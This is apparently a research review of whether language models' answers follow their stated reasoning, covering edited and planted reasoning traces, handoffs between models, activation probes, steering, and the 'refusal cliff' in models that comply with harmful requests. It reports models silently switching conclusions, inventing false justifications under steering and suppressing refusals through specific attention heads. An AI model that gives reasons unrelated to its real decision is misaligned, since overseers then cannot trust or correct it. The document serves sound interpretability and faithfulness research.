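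Comparing R1-32B with OR1 gives some evidence about how training affects consistency. Skywork produced OR1 by training R1-32B further with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. OR1's consistency was 11 points lower than R1-32B's on GPQA and 32 points lower on MMLU. OR1 tended to repeat itself on MMLU, averaging 6,623 tokens after plausible edits, which may have spoiled some of its answers. But repetition can't explain the whole drop, because OR1 scored lower than R1-32B even when it had to answer immediately (60.41% against 91.98% after plausible edits). A model rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive to follow a wrong conclusion, so some of the lost consistency may reflect better judgment.

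### False steps in the middle of a draft

Xiong and colleagues also inserted false steps earlier in the draft and let the model finish it. One kind of step restated the answer options under different letters. A model could pass by adopting the new letters and changing its conclusion to match, or by pointing out the discrepancy and keeping its conclusion. On GPQA, R1-32B passed 46.38% of the time when the step was worded as a routine check of the options and 62.85% of the time when it was worded as a reliable external correction. If this carries over to handoffs, a reviewer who fixes a stated reason should label the fix as a correction rather than silently overwrite the old text.

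A model can openly reject a false reasoning step and still be influenced by it. In one example, QwQ originally chose C. After a step that misquoted one of the options, it objected that the user had supplied different options, but then chose B.

### Replacing the whole trace

Pasting a new conclusion onto a draft leaves the contrary reasoning in place. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes a more thorough change, in which researchers replaced the reasoning itself. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small maze where it has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each prompt shows the current board. The researchers paired the board from one decision with the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, then forced the model to choose a direction immediately. For example, the board might come from a turn when the agent moved up, and the reasoning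 from a turn when it moved left.

The experiment used 396 pairs in which the transplanted reasoning did not match the board in the prompt, with the reasoning cut to roughly its first 10%, 50% or 90%. At the 90% cut, the model's top choice was the move from the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs, where the reasoning matched the board. The board therefore still had some influence, but much less than the reasoning did.

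The results for the 10% cut are harder to interpret. The model still gave the transplanted move an average probability of about 0.6 or more, whereas in the paper's unedited runs, the move the agent eventually made had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning. The mismatched pairs may therefore not be typical decisions.

An instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning hardly helped. It changed the forced move in 5.8% of cases and produced the intended move in only 1.0%. A developer who passes on a full trace probably can't rely on a prompt instruction for the writing call to ignore the parts that no longer apply.

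Adding a single sentence to the agent's reasoning could also change its move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning partway through and inserted a sentence claiming that, on another look at the grid, the agent's second-favourite move was correct. The agent switched to that move every time when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preference in 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the claim about the move.

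Bare assertions may have worked better here than in the thinking drafts partly because the agent was less confident in its choice. R1-32B followed direct edits on GPQA only 40.47% of the time, even when it had to answer immediately. Those edits came after a complete draft, when the model had presumably settled on an answer. The maze sentences often came while the agent was still undecided, and they supported a move that was already its second choice.

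### Editing activations instead of text

The same researchers tried to change the agent's move by editing its internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They edited at most the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations for those tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in only 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

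The researchers caution that the model may still use the information at that point despite these failures. The comparison with text is also uneven. Swapping the text replaced the whole trace, but the window covered less than 1% of a typical trace (the agent's reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens), so the model could still draw on the rest.

### Resampling a model's own reasoning

Edited reasoning contains material that the model didn't write for that prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) avoided this by using the natural variation in a model's reasoning. The study gave four open-weight models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, each model wrote five separate reasoning traces, then five responses from each trace. A judge model scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Since the request stays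 the same, any systematic difference between the groups of responses must come from the traces.

GPT-OSS-20B produced five reasoning traces for one request, a social-media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. The researchers then drew ten responses from each trace. The model refused every time after three of the traces and complied almost fully after the other two.

Averaged over all requests, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.045 to 0.003 for GPT-OSS-20B once the trace was fixed, and from 0.212 to 0.108 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Some of this drop comes from computing the standard deviation within smaller groups. If just one response in 25 complies, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 responses, but the average within five groups of five is 0.08, whatever the traces contain. This could account for a good part of the drop for the DeepSeek model, but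 it's too small to explain the drop for GPT-OSS-20B or for requests like the one about surrogacy.

To find where the outcome became fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 requests per model for which the choice of trace clearly affected the outcome. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. The outcomes converged gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but often after the first sentence in the DeepSeek model.

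Small differences in that sentence could decide whether the model complied. For a request to build a hoax website, the opening "so I need to create" the site led to an average compliance score of 0.60 over 15 attempts, while the almost identical "so the user is asking me to create" it led to 0.00. In a second model distilled from the same teacher, the scores were 1.00 and 0.00.

Neither opening gives a reason for complying or refusing, yet the response depended heavily on this wording, which a reader would probably overlook. If a developer shortened such a trace to its stated reasons before passing it on, the wording could be lost, and the writing call might behave differently even though the summary was accurate.

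### Planting bad reasoning and letting the model continue

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested how 12 open-weight models respond to flawed reasoning when they can keep thinking before they answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 7,186 questions, in seven tasks that range from programming to law. The researchers placed the argument at the start of each model's thinking and let the model continue from there. They counted only cases where the argument disagreed with the model's original position.

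A model had to meet two conditions to count as faithful. First, its output had to be consistent both with and without the planted argument, meaning that the model explicitly explained any change of position. Second, the planted argument had to lead the model to take a different position from the original in its new thinking or its answer.

Suppose a model originally answers 15 and the planted argument leads to 12. The model passes if it continues to 12, and fails the first condition if it writes 15 without comment. A third response, pointing out the error and returning to 15, would be the best of the three for a user. It meets the first condition but appears to fail the second under the paper's formula, because the model's position hasn't changed.

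Overall, 49.7% of cases counted as unfaithful. This isn't simply a rate of bad behaviour, because the second condition penalises open corrections. But most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument, so unexplained changes of position were a bigger problem than these corrections.

Faithfulness was lowest in programming (24.18%) and mathematics (28.06%) and highest in law (70.17%). Han and colleagues suggest that an error in a proof or program forces a model to change course, often silently, whereas a legal argument can lead to several conclusions. The direct path probably contributes too, as it did with the program traces that Somov and colleagues edited.

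The models also failed at different points. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often stopped following the planted argument as soon as their own thinking began. Models from the Qwen and R1 families more often reached one position in their thinking but gave another in the explanation or answer. The later failure is more worrying for a handoff because the text contradicts the reasoning that was supposed to guide it.

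Han and colleagues found a training effect similar to the one in OR1. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness from 60.05% to 46.32% in MiMo-7B, and from 61.38% to 50.93% in Olmo-3-7B. MiMo-7B trained with reinforcement learning but without the worked examples scored 58.74%, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

### Continuing another model's reasoning

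A handoff often goes to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model start solving a mathematics problem and another finish it, using 5,000 test problems from the MATH dataset. They cut the first model's solution at 25%, 50% or 75% of its total log-probability, which doesn't correspond exactly to length. The second model received the original question and the partial solution.

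| Start of the solution | LLaMA-3.1-8B finishes | Gemma-3-1B finishes |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (the model works alone) | 47.76% | 36.28% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 25% | 43.60% | 41.76% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 50% | 53.24% | 49.86% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 75% | 63.80% | 55.26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, 25% | 42.18% | 36.16% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, 50% | 46.26% | 38.50% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, 75% | 50.06% | 41.98% |

Longer partial solutions helped more, but short ones could hurt. LLaMA-3.1-8B solved fewer problems when given a quarter of a stronger model's solution than it did alone. Lu and colleagues attribute poor results mainly to differences in reasoning style between model families. Their table doesn't support this very well, because LLaMA-3.1-8B did better continuing Gemma-3-4B's reasoning than LLaMA-3.1-70B's, wherever the reasoning was cut off. The quality of the source model may matter more, since Gemma-3-4B solved 68.06%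 of the problems alone and LLaMA-3.1-70B solved 60.80%. The prompt for continuing a solution also differed from the prompt for working alone, which might explain some of the losses with short partial solutions.

These scores measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the second model followed the reasoning. It might have copied an answer already in the text or solved the problem from the question alone.

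Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, distinguished between these possibilities. Three models supplied reasoning, and four weaker models received it in ten growing portions. The receivers either had to answer at once or could reason further first. The researchers recorded when each receiver first got the answer right and whether the supplied text had already stated the answer.

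When the receivers had to answer without reasoning further, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, came only once the text had stated the answer, so they were mostly extracting it. When they could continue reasoning, 88.11% came before that point, so they were often building on a partial solution. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the text stated the answer. The receivers probably knew many of those answers already.

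A model can answer incorrectly even when the reasoning it receives states the right answer. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gave reasoning from GPT-6 Astra to other models, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Astra's reasoning stated the right answer to 73 of 80 questions. Haiku made 18 errors, and in 15 of them the reasoning it had received included the right answer. Astra's reasoning uses compact notation, which may be hard for another model to read. A full trace is therefore not necessarily more useful to the second model than a short reason in plain language.

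### Old reasons and new evidence

Circumstances can change between the decision and the writing. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) tested what happens when new evidence arrives but the earlier reasoning stays in place. They used *diffusion* language models, which fill in blanks throughout a response over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They could therefore blank out an answer and have the model fill it in again without changing the reasoning around it.

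Three such models answered 150 multiple-choice questions and received the relevant evidence partway through each response. They got 55.6% right when only their earlier answer was blanked out, and 96.7% when their earlier reasoning was blanked out too. When the evidence was false and both parts were blanked out, the models chose the answer it supported 90.0% of the time. Removing the old reasoning thus made the models follow the current evidence, whether or not it was true.

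In another test, Liao and Li replaced the reasoning with reasoning the same model had written when given opposite evidence. As a control, they shuffled the words of the replacement. The coherent version moved answers 28.3 percentage points further towards its conclusion than the shuffled version did, so the models were responding to the meaning of the reasoning and not only to the presence of certain words.

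Across 100 questions with short free-form answers, blanking out the reasoning as well as the answer gave an extra gain of 46 points in one model, 63 in another and 1 in the third, Dream, after allowing for the effect of rewriting without evidence. All three are small models of an unusual design, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to ordinary chat models.

If a similar effect occurs in the group-chat assistant, the writing call could still produce a correction based on the old reason even if a colleague posts the correct deadline just after the decision step finishes. Rerunning only the writing call might not fix this. The system would need to discard the old reason and decide again.

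### Why the results differ

The share of outputs that follow altered reasoning ranges from under 20% for QwQ to 68.9% for the maze agent and 100% for some one-sentence edits. This variation comes partly from differences between the models and partly from differences between the experiments.

The results of these experiments depend partly on how much of the reasoning is changed. If only the last sentence of a draft is changed, the model has to choose between that sentence and everything before it, and it may reject the edit because it is relying on the rest of the draft. Low consistency in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. When the entire trace is replaced, the only contradiction the model faces is between the reasoning and the prompt.

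The direct path also matters. On a factual question such as the one about Tunisia, a model may remember the answer and not need the draft. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes a task in which the direct path contributes little. A model writes out a trace as it counts certain items in a long prompt. Accuracy fell from 95% to 59% when the researchers cut off the final step's access to the trace, but stayed at 95% when they instead cut off its access to the items in the prompt. Counting everything again in one step is hard, so the model took the total from its trace.

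Letting a model reconsider before it answers can make it use the supplied reasoning less or more. The maze agent had to choose a move immediately, so it could not write that the reasoning described a different board. R1-7B followed edited conclusions much less often when it could explain itself first. But when the reasoning was partial but sound, as in the AIME results, the chance to write more helped models use it.

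### Conditions closest to a real handoff

In a typical handoff, the stated reasons support the decision, and the writing call also sees the original input and can write freely. Experiments with pasted conclusions differ from this because the reasons do not support the decision, and those with forced moves differ because the model cannot write freely. The maze results are most relevant to systems where the second step outputs only a label or a command.

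Most of these experiments also insert text where the model's own thinking would be, whereas a separate writing call receives the reasons in its prompt. When Han and colleagues passed planted reasoning to commercial models through ordinary conversation turns, the models often treated it as something the user had written. The researchers considered this a defect in the test and left those results out of their main analysis, but it is the normal situation for a system with two separate calls. In such a system, the model writing the text may be more or less likely to accept reasons it treats as a user's than reasons it treats as its own.

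*Reasoning Relay* has a similar setup, in which a second model receives the question and another model's reasoning in a prompt and then writes freely, but it scores only the final answer. The experiment that resamples refusals uses natural reasoning and free responses, though it reduces each response to a compliance score.

A developer could adapt the resampling method to the group-chat assistant without editing any text. The decision step would run several times on the same chat and state its reasons as ordinary text each time. The writing call would then produce several messages from each set of reasons. If messages that share a set of reasons make the same point much more often than messages that share only the chat, the writing call is using something in those reasons. This would work even with commercial models that hide their raw reasoning. To find out whether the writing call depends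 on the stated point or only on the phrasing, the developer could have another model reword each set of reasons and repeat the test.

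## What internal activations show about the decision and its reasons

Editing or resampling a model's reasoning can show whether the output depends on that reasoning, but not when the model made its decision. The model might decide before it writes any reasoning, then write reasons that fit the decision. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for early decisions in its activations.

### How a probe works

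A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. To build one for the group-chat assistant, a researcher would run the model on several hundred conversations and save its activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the reasoning starts. The researcher would then label each conversation with the decision the model eventually made. The saved activations for one conversation are a list of several thousand numbers, h. A logistic regression, a common kind of probe, turns this list into a probability:

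P(speak | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by the corresponding weight in w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on new conversations.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one decision is rare. If the assistant speaks 13% of the time, a probe that always predicts silence is right 87% of the time without learning anything. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random case where the model spoke above a random case where it stayed silent. Suppose two "speak" cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two "silent" cases score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the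 AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that the model has already decided. Activations also encode what the chat is about, and if the assistant usually speaks when people dispute a date, a probe could predict its decision just by detecting the dispute. One check is to train a classifier on the words of the chat alone. If the classifier does about as well as the probe, the activations add little to what the text already predicts.

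A high AUROC also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because later computations may not depend on it. To test this, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes, a method called *steering*. In the maze experiments, steering the agent towards a particular move worked no better than adding a random pattern.

### A decision that forms during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent probed Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to speak in a group conversation. The model never writes a message, so the study tests the link between the decision and the reasons, but not between the reasons and the text.

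Just before the reasoning began, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end.

The low early score doesn't seem to come from a weak probe. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide immediately, and at the same position the probe predicted that version's decisions with an AUROC of 0.997.

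They also compared only conversations of the same kind. The conversations that called for the assistant to speak came from specially written scenarios, while many of the others were ordinary background chat, so a probe trained on the mixture could score well by distinguishing the two sources.

The late rise is harder to interpret. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have written "so I should stay silent", and a probe at that point may only be detecting this sentence. Mendi and Bent give this warning about probes for the model's reasons, and it applies equally to probes for its decision. Their text-only classifier was given the conversation but not the reasoning, so a classifier given both would be a fairer comparison for the 0.976.

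The early result is also limited to short, three-line conversations. With full conversations, the probe did modestly better than the text-only classifier before the reasoning began, so the model may sometimes lean towards a decision early. An AUROC near 0.66 is compatible with the prompt largely determining the decision, even if the model has to reason before a simple probe can detect it. In one of the paper's reinforcement-learning runs, all eight attempts earned the same reward for about 15 in 16 prompts, which suggests that the model usually made the same decision each time.

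### When the stated reason appears

Mendi and Bent also trained a probe to predict which of the five kinds of opening a conversation contained. Before the reasoning, its accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 20% for guessing and about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, it had fallen to 33.5%. The model's activations apparently encode the kind of opening before the model decides whether to speak.

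In 89 conversations, the kind of opening the model stated as its reason differed from the dataset's label. Before the reasoning, the probe's prediction matched the label in 34.8% of them and the stated reason in 25.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. At the end of the reasoning, it matched the stated reason in 40.4% and the label in 20.2%. Either the model arrived at its stated reason while it was reasoning, or the later probe picked up the reason from the text already written.

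The categories are also unreliable. When two people independently sorted 120 of the reasoning traces, they chose the same category only 38.3% of the time. So a category that seems wrong in the model's reasoning may be a reasonable reading of the conversation.

### Separating the content of the reasoning from its presence

Because a probe can't establish that the reasoning affected the decision, Mendi and Bent also edited the reasoning. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Given the filler result, the 27.7% may not reflect how often the missing half mattered.

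Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B speaks almost every time, and the filler seems to push it back towards that default. The shopping experiment had a similar problem, because the presence of the deleted token mattered much more than its content.

Keeping the first half of the real reasoning therefore preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did. The effect of content is modest but far too large to be chance. It suggests that the first half helps the model decide, even though a probe can't yet predict the decision at the halfway point.

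### Asking for reasons changes the decision

Qwen3-8B can run with or without reasoning, so Mendi and Bent could compare the same weights in both modes on 400 moments from conversations. The published rates imply that the assistant should have spoken at 38 of these moments and stayed silent at 362.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spoke when it should have stayed silent | 98.9% (358 of 362) | 23.2% (84 of 362) |
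| Stayed silent when it should have spoken | 2.6% (1 of 38) | 57.9% (22 of 38) |

Without reasoning, the model interrupts too often to be useful as a group-chat assistant. With reasoning, it interrupts much less but misses more than half of the openings where it should speak. Reasoning can also make a model less cautious. When Mendi and Bent asked GPT-5.1 to reason, its rate of unnecessary interruptions rose from 47.3% to 73.2%, and its rate of missed openings fell from 31.2% to 18.8%, though the missed-opening rates appear to be based on very few openings.

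If an assistant doesn't reason before deciding whether to speak, a developer can't find out why it spoke by turning reasoning on and asking again. With reasoning on, the model may decide differently, or it may reach the same decision in another way. If the writing step needs reasons, the developer should test the decision step with the reasoning it will use in practice.

### Decisions that probes can predict before the reasoning

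Other studies have found much stronger signs of early decisions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small chat models from 2024 on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They took the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning. Their probe is even simpler than a logistic regression. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction.

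In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choosing whether to call a software tool. This choice is more like the group-chat assistant's.

| Decision | AUROC before reasoning | Text-only classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speak or stay silent (Mendi and Bent) | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Call a tool or not (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | above 0.90 | none |
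| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? (Cox and colleagues) | 0.99–1.00 | none |
| Is an action socially acceptable? (Cox and colleagues) | 0.99–1.00 | none |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? (Cox and colleagues) | 0.81–0.96 | none |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? (Cox and colleagues) | 0.69–0.88 | none |

Some of the difference comes from the tasks. One anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the Second World War, and a model can answer it without reasoning. The logic questions, such as working out the order of three books on a shelf, take several steps. Reasoning helped most on the logic questions, and the probes did worst on them.

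That pattern holds between tasks but not between models. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the logic questions from 65.4% to 89.6%, a far larger gain than the other models made, yet its answers were the easiest to predict in advance. The model may form a fairly good first guess and then use the reasoning to correct it.

*Reasoning Theater* reports a similar difference between tasks in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly test recall, a probe could find the final answer in the activations long before a reader could tell it from the reasoning. On difficult science questions that need several steps, the models showed more genuine reasoning.

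Both of the other studies include the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. Cox and colleagues could predict its answers well only on the anachronism questions, while Esakkiraja and colleagues found strong early signals for its tool calls. Whether a model's decision can be read from its activations before it reasons can therefore depend on the task.

The lack of text-only comparisons also makes the probes' scores harder to interpret. When a model usually answers correctly, a probe that detects something odd about an iPhone in 1945 will predict its answer well, whether or not the model has committed to that answer. Similarly, if a user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, the prompt contains most of what determines whether the model will call a tool. One of the two tool tests also takes the requests that the tools can't handle from one dataset and those they can from another, so a probe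 might partly learn to tell the datasets apart, as Mendi and Bent warn. Until someone runs the same controls on these tasks, the probes' scores above 0.9 are good evidence that the decision is predictable, but weaker evidence that the model has made it.

An early decision can also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models usually kept their answers. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism questions, where the probes had predicted the answers almost perfectly, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers. A model at the writing step could likewise start with a clear preference and still follow a stated reason that contradicts it.

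### False reasons for an imposed decision

Both studies also used steering to check whether the predicted decision affects the output. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average difference v between activations before tool calls and before other responses, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α away from it. The strongest settings changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. Cox and colleagues likewise changed more answers with their probe's direction than with random directions of the same size, but had little success with GPT-OSS 20B.

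These results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that an early decision caused the final choice. Both teams kept adding the direction while the model wrote, including when it produced its final answer or action, so they may have changed the final choice directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a future test that stops adding the direction before the answer.

The reasoning that the models wrote under steering is more relevant to handoffs. In one example, a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. Qwen3-4B normally called a search tool with that city. When steered away from tools, it wrote that the tool might also need the state and that the request was incomplete, then asked for more details. That reason is believable, but the steering caused the change. A writing step that received this reason would ask the user about their location, and nobody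 reading the record would have cause to doubt the reason.

Steering towards tools produced less believable reasons. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on this test. In 53 of them, Qwen3-4B invented facts, settings or a user's wish to justify the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

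In Cox and colleagues' experiments, steering made one model write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, a false claim that supports the steered answer to a question about sport. In other cases, the model's premises were true but its answer contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

These examples show that a model can write a fluent justification for a decision that had another cause. Because steering is artificial, they don't show how often models invent reasons in ordinary use. Checking that the reasons support the decision would catch the mistake about the limes, but not the one about Pleasanton.

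### Changing the order of deciding and explaining

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the order of reasoning and deciding. They did not use probes, but trained one version of a model to write its reasoning before its decision and another to give its decision before an explanation. One of their tasks is to choose a direction for a car in an underground car park from camera images.

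The version that reasoned first depended heavily on what it had written. Its F1 score fell from 72.14% to 11.84% when the researchers replaced every reasoning trace with the same passage recommending a right turn, and to 16.80% when they reversed only the direction words in the model's own reasoning. Lin and colleagues infer that the model follows the reasoning's conclusion and doesn't merely match words. However, the reasoning usually ended by stating the decision, and the reversal changed that sentence too, so the model may just have copied it.

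On a second task, plotting a route to a target, a mismatched passage raised the model's average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The passage recommended a general direction but gave no coordinates, so the model presumably took those from the image. A handoff may similarly control only the parts of the output that it specifies, while the direct path determines the rest.

Deciding first worked slightly better than reasoning first, scoring 74.50% on the direction task. The two versions were trained differently, so the order alone may not explain the gain. A third version, trained on a mixture of both formats, offers a better comparison because it uses the same weights for both orders. It scored 74.04% when it decided first and 71.71% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first did help a less capable model, raising its score from 63.73% without reasoning to 68.89%.

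The swapped passages suggest, if anything, that this model bases its decision on its reasoning when it reasons first. These results don't show that models that reason first have already decided beforehand. When the required format puts the decision first, the explanation can't have influenced the decision, but it may still describe the cause accurately and could influence a later writing step.

### The refusal cliff

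A model may also lean towards a decision throughout its reasoning and then write something else. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for this in models' responses to harmful requests. They trained a probe to estimate the probability that the model would refuse, using the activations h at token position j:

P(refusal | h_j) = σ(Wᵀh_j + b)

This is the same kind of formula as for the decision to speak, with W as the list of weights. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had answered. For each one, they took the activations from the last layer at the final token before the visible answer. The probe classified more than 95% of new examples correctly.

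They then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning and called its output the *refusal score*. In several models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning, levelled off at a high value, and dropped sharply over the last few tokens. Yin and colleagues call this drop the *refusal cliff*. It coincides with the standard markers that close the thinking section and is larger in deeper layers.

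The reasoning contributes to the drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

### Tracing the drop to attention heads

The closing markers are almost identical in every response, so any information there about a particular request has to come from earlier text. Components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer of a model contains many of them. To estimate one head's effect, Yin and colleagues took what that head alone added to the activations at the drop, Δh, and put it through the probe without the final conversion to a probability:

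s = WᵀΔh + b

A low score s means the head pushes towards compliance. Most heads had little effect, but a few, mainly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Yin and colleagues call these *refusal suppression heads*.

The scores are approximate because the probe was trained on the last layer's activations, and later layers may change what an earlier head contributes. The researchers therefore tested the heads directly by setting their outputs to zero. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer to below 10%. The unmodified 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 31.2% and 32.0% of requests in one of the two tests.

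This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because removing the heads changed what the models wrote. But the tests used harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would also do well on them. Yin and colleagues warn that heads may serve several purposes, so removing them can damage other abilities, and that removing many can make the model's text incoherent.

### Intention to refuse or recognition of harm

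Yin and colleagues interpret a high refusal score as an intention to refuse. Their training examples don't distinguish this intention from recognising that a request is harmful. Every refused request was harmful and every answered request was harmless, so a probe that had learned only to detect harm would classify them all correctly.

If the probe measures intention, the cliff means that the model plans to refuse and something overrides the plan at the last moment. If the probe measures recognition of harm, the model may recognize the request as harmful throughout but never intend to refuse. The score could then drop because the model has moved from assessing the request to writing its answer.

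The researchers trained the probe on the final token before the answer, where the score drops, but applied it to the middle of the reasoning, which adds to the uncertainty. Probes don't always transfer like this. One that Mendi and Bent trained on short conversations did little better than chance on full ones. The score is therefore probably most reliable after the drop, where a low value correctly predicts that the model will comply.

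Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled refusals, and their results are some evidence against an intention that lasts until the end. For the requests they selected, one of these DeepSeek-distilled models, with 8 billion parameters, often settled on complying or refusing after its first sentence of reasoning. If the model was already likely to comply by then, a high score later in the reasoning is easier to explain as recognition of harm. But the two studies used different requests, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

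Researchers could train a better probe using only harmful requests, some that the model refused and some that it answered, so that detecting harm would not help the probe tell them apart. They could also test the probe on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, which should score high only if the probe detects an intention to refuse rather than recognition of harm.

Some models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, show little or no cliff, and their scores may even rise at the end. Yin and colleagues attribute this to better safety training. But these models usually refuse harmful requests, so both interpretations predict a high score at the end, and the absence of a cliff doesn't show which one is right. Finding the suppression heads also doesn't explain why some models' training produced them.

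*First Token Matters* (2026) instead places the suppression of refusal at the start of the reasoning. The study used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In the deeper layers, words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top, ahead of words that typically open a refusal. This happened both when the model eventually gave a harmful answer and when it didn't, so the opening word alone can't explain which outcome occurred.

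### What a separate writing call receives

The refusal cliff occurs within one response, where the answer tokens can use activations from the reasoning. A separate writing call instead computes new activations from the text in its prompt, so any leaning that the decision step didn't state is lost.

If the decision step writes "refuse" in a separate field, the writing call receives a clear instruction, whatever happened to the refusal score. If the decision step only describes the request as harmful without stating a decision, the writing call has to make the decision itself and may comply.

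## Attempts to make later output follow the earlier reasoning

Putting a decision in its own field passes it to the writing call, but the resulting text can still differ from the decision. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the later step's task, input and instructions, and by changing how they train the model. Measured reliance on the earlier reasoning improved most when the last step was done without the model.

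### Letting software compute the output

In the checklist experiments, the model filled in a checklist and then worked out the grade or verdict it implied. Somov and colleagues repeated the experiments on eight models, using a software tool to work out the grade or verdict instead. The model still filled in the checklist, but then copied the entries into a request to the tool, and the tool's result counted as the model's output. If the researchers changed one True to False and the model copied the edited list, the tool returned a grade one point lower.

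F_ID measures agreement before an edit, and F_Strong measures agreement both before and after it. With the tool, the gap between them fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were small models grading chemistry answers on RiceChem, where Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B a gap of 0.18. The paper's main table gives Falcon-3 3B the same gap without the tool, so the tool may not have helped that model.

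The size of the improvement on the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC is also uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of starting figures. The section on tools lists the original gaps as 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, while the main table lists them as 0.41 and 0.17. The larger figures may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, in which the gaps on this dataset were much wider. The tool helped whichever figures are correct, since every model's gap was at most 0.03 with it. But the improvement for Qwen-3 1.7B could be about 0.6 or only about 0.15.

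The tool also changes two things. The model no longer has to apply the rule, and it can no longer write its own grade, which closes the direct path. Somov and colleagues credit the first change for most of the improvement, but for the program traces in CRUXEval they credit the second, because the larger Qwen models could run the short programs themselves. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment can't separate them, because copying a list is easy whether the model had been misapplying the rule or writing its own grade.

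Following the record more closely did not make the answers more accurate. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy with the tool was almost unchanged on RiceChem (28% to 29%), but fell from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval and from 49% to 28% on TabFact, where the record is a formal query about a table. Falcon-3 7B got 86% of the TabFact questions right with no query, 56% when it wrote a query and then answered, and 20% when software ran the query. Guessing between true and false would get about 50%, so many of its queries probably didn't run. Without the tool, the model could write a bad query and still read the right answer off the table.

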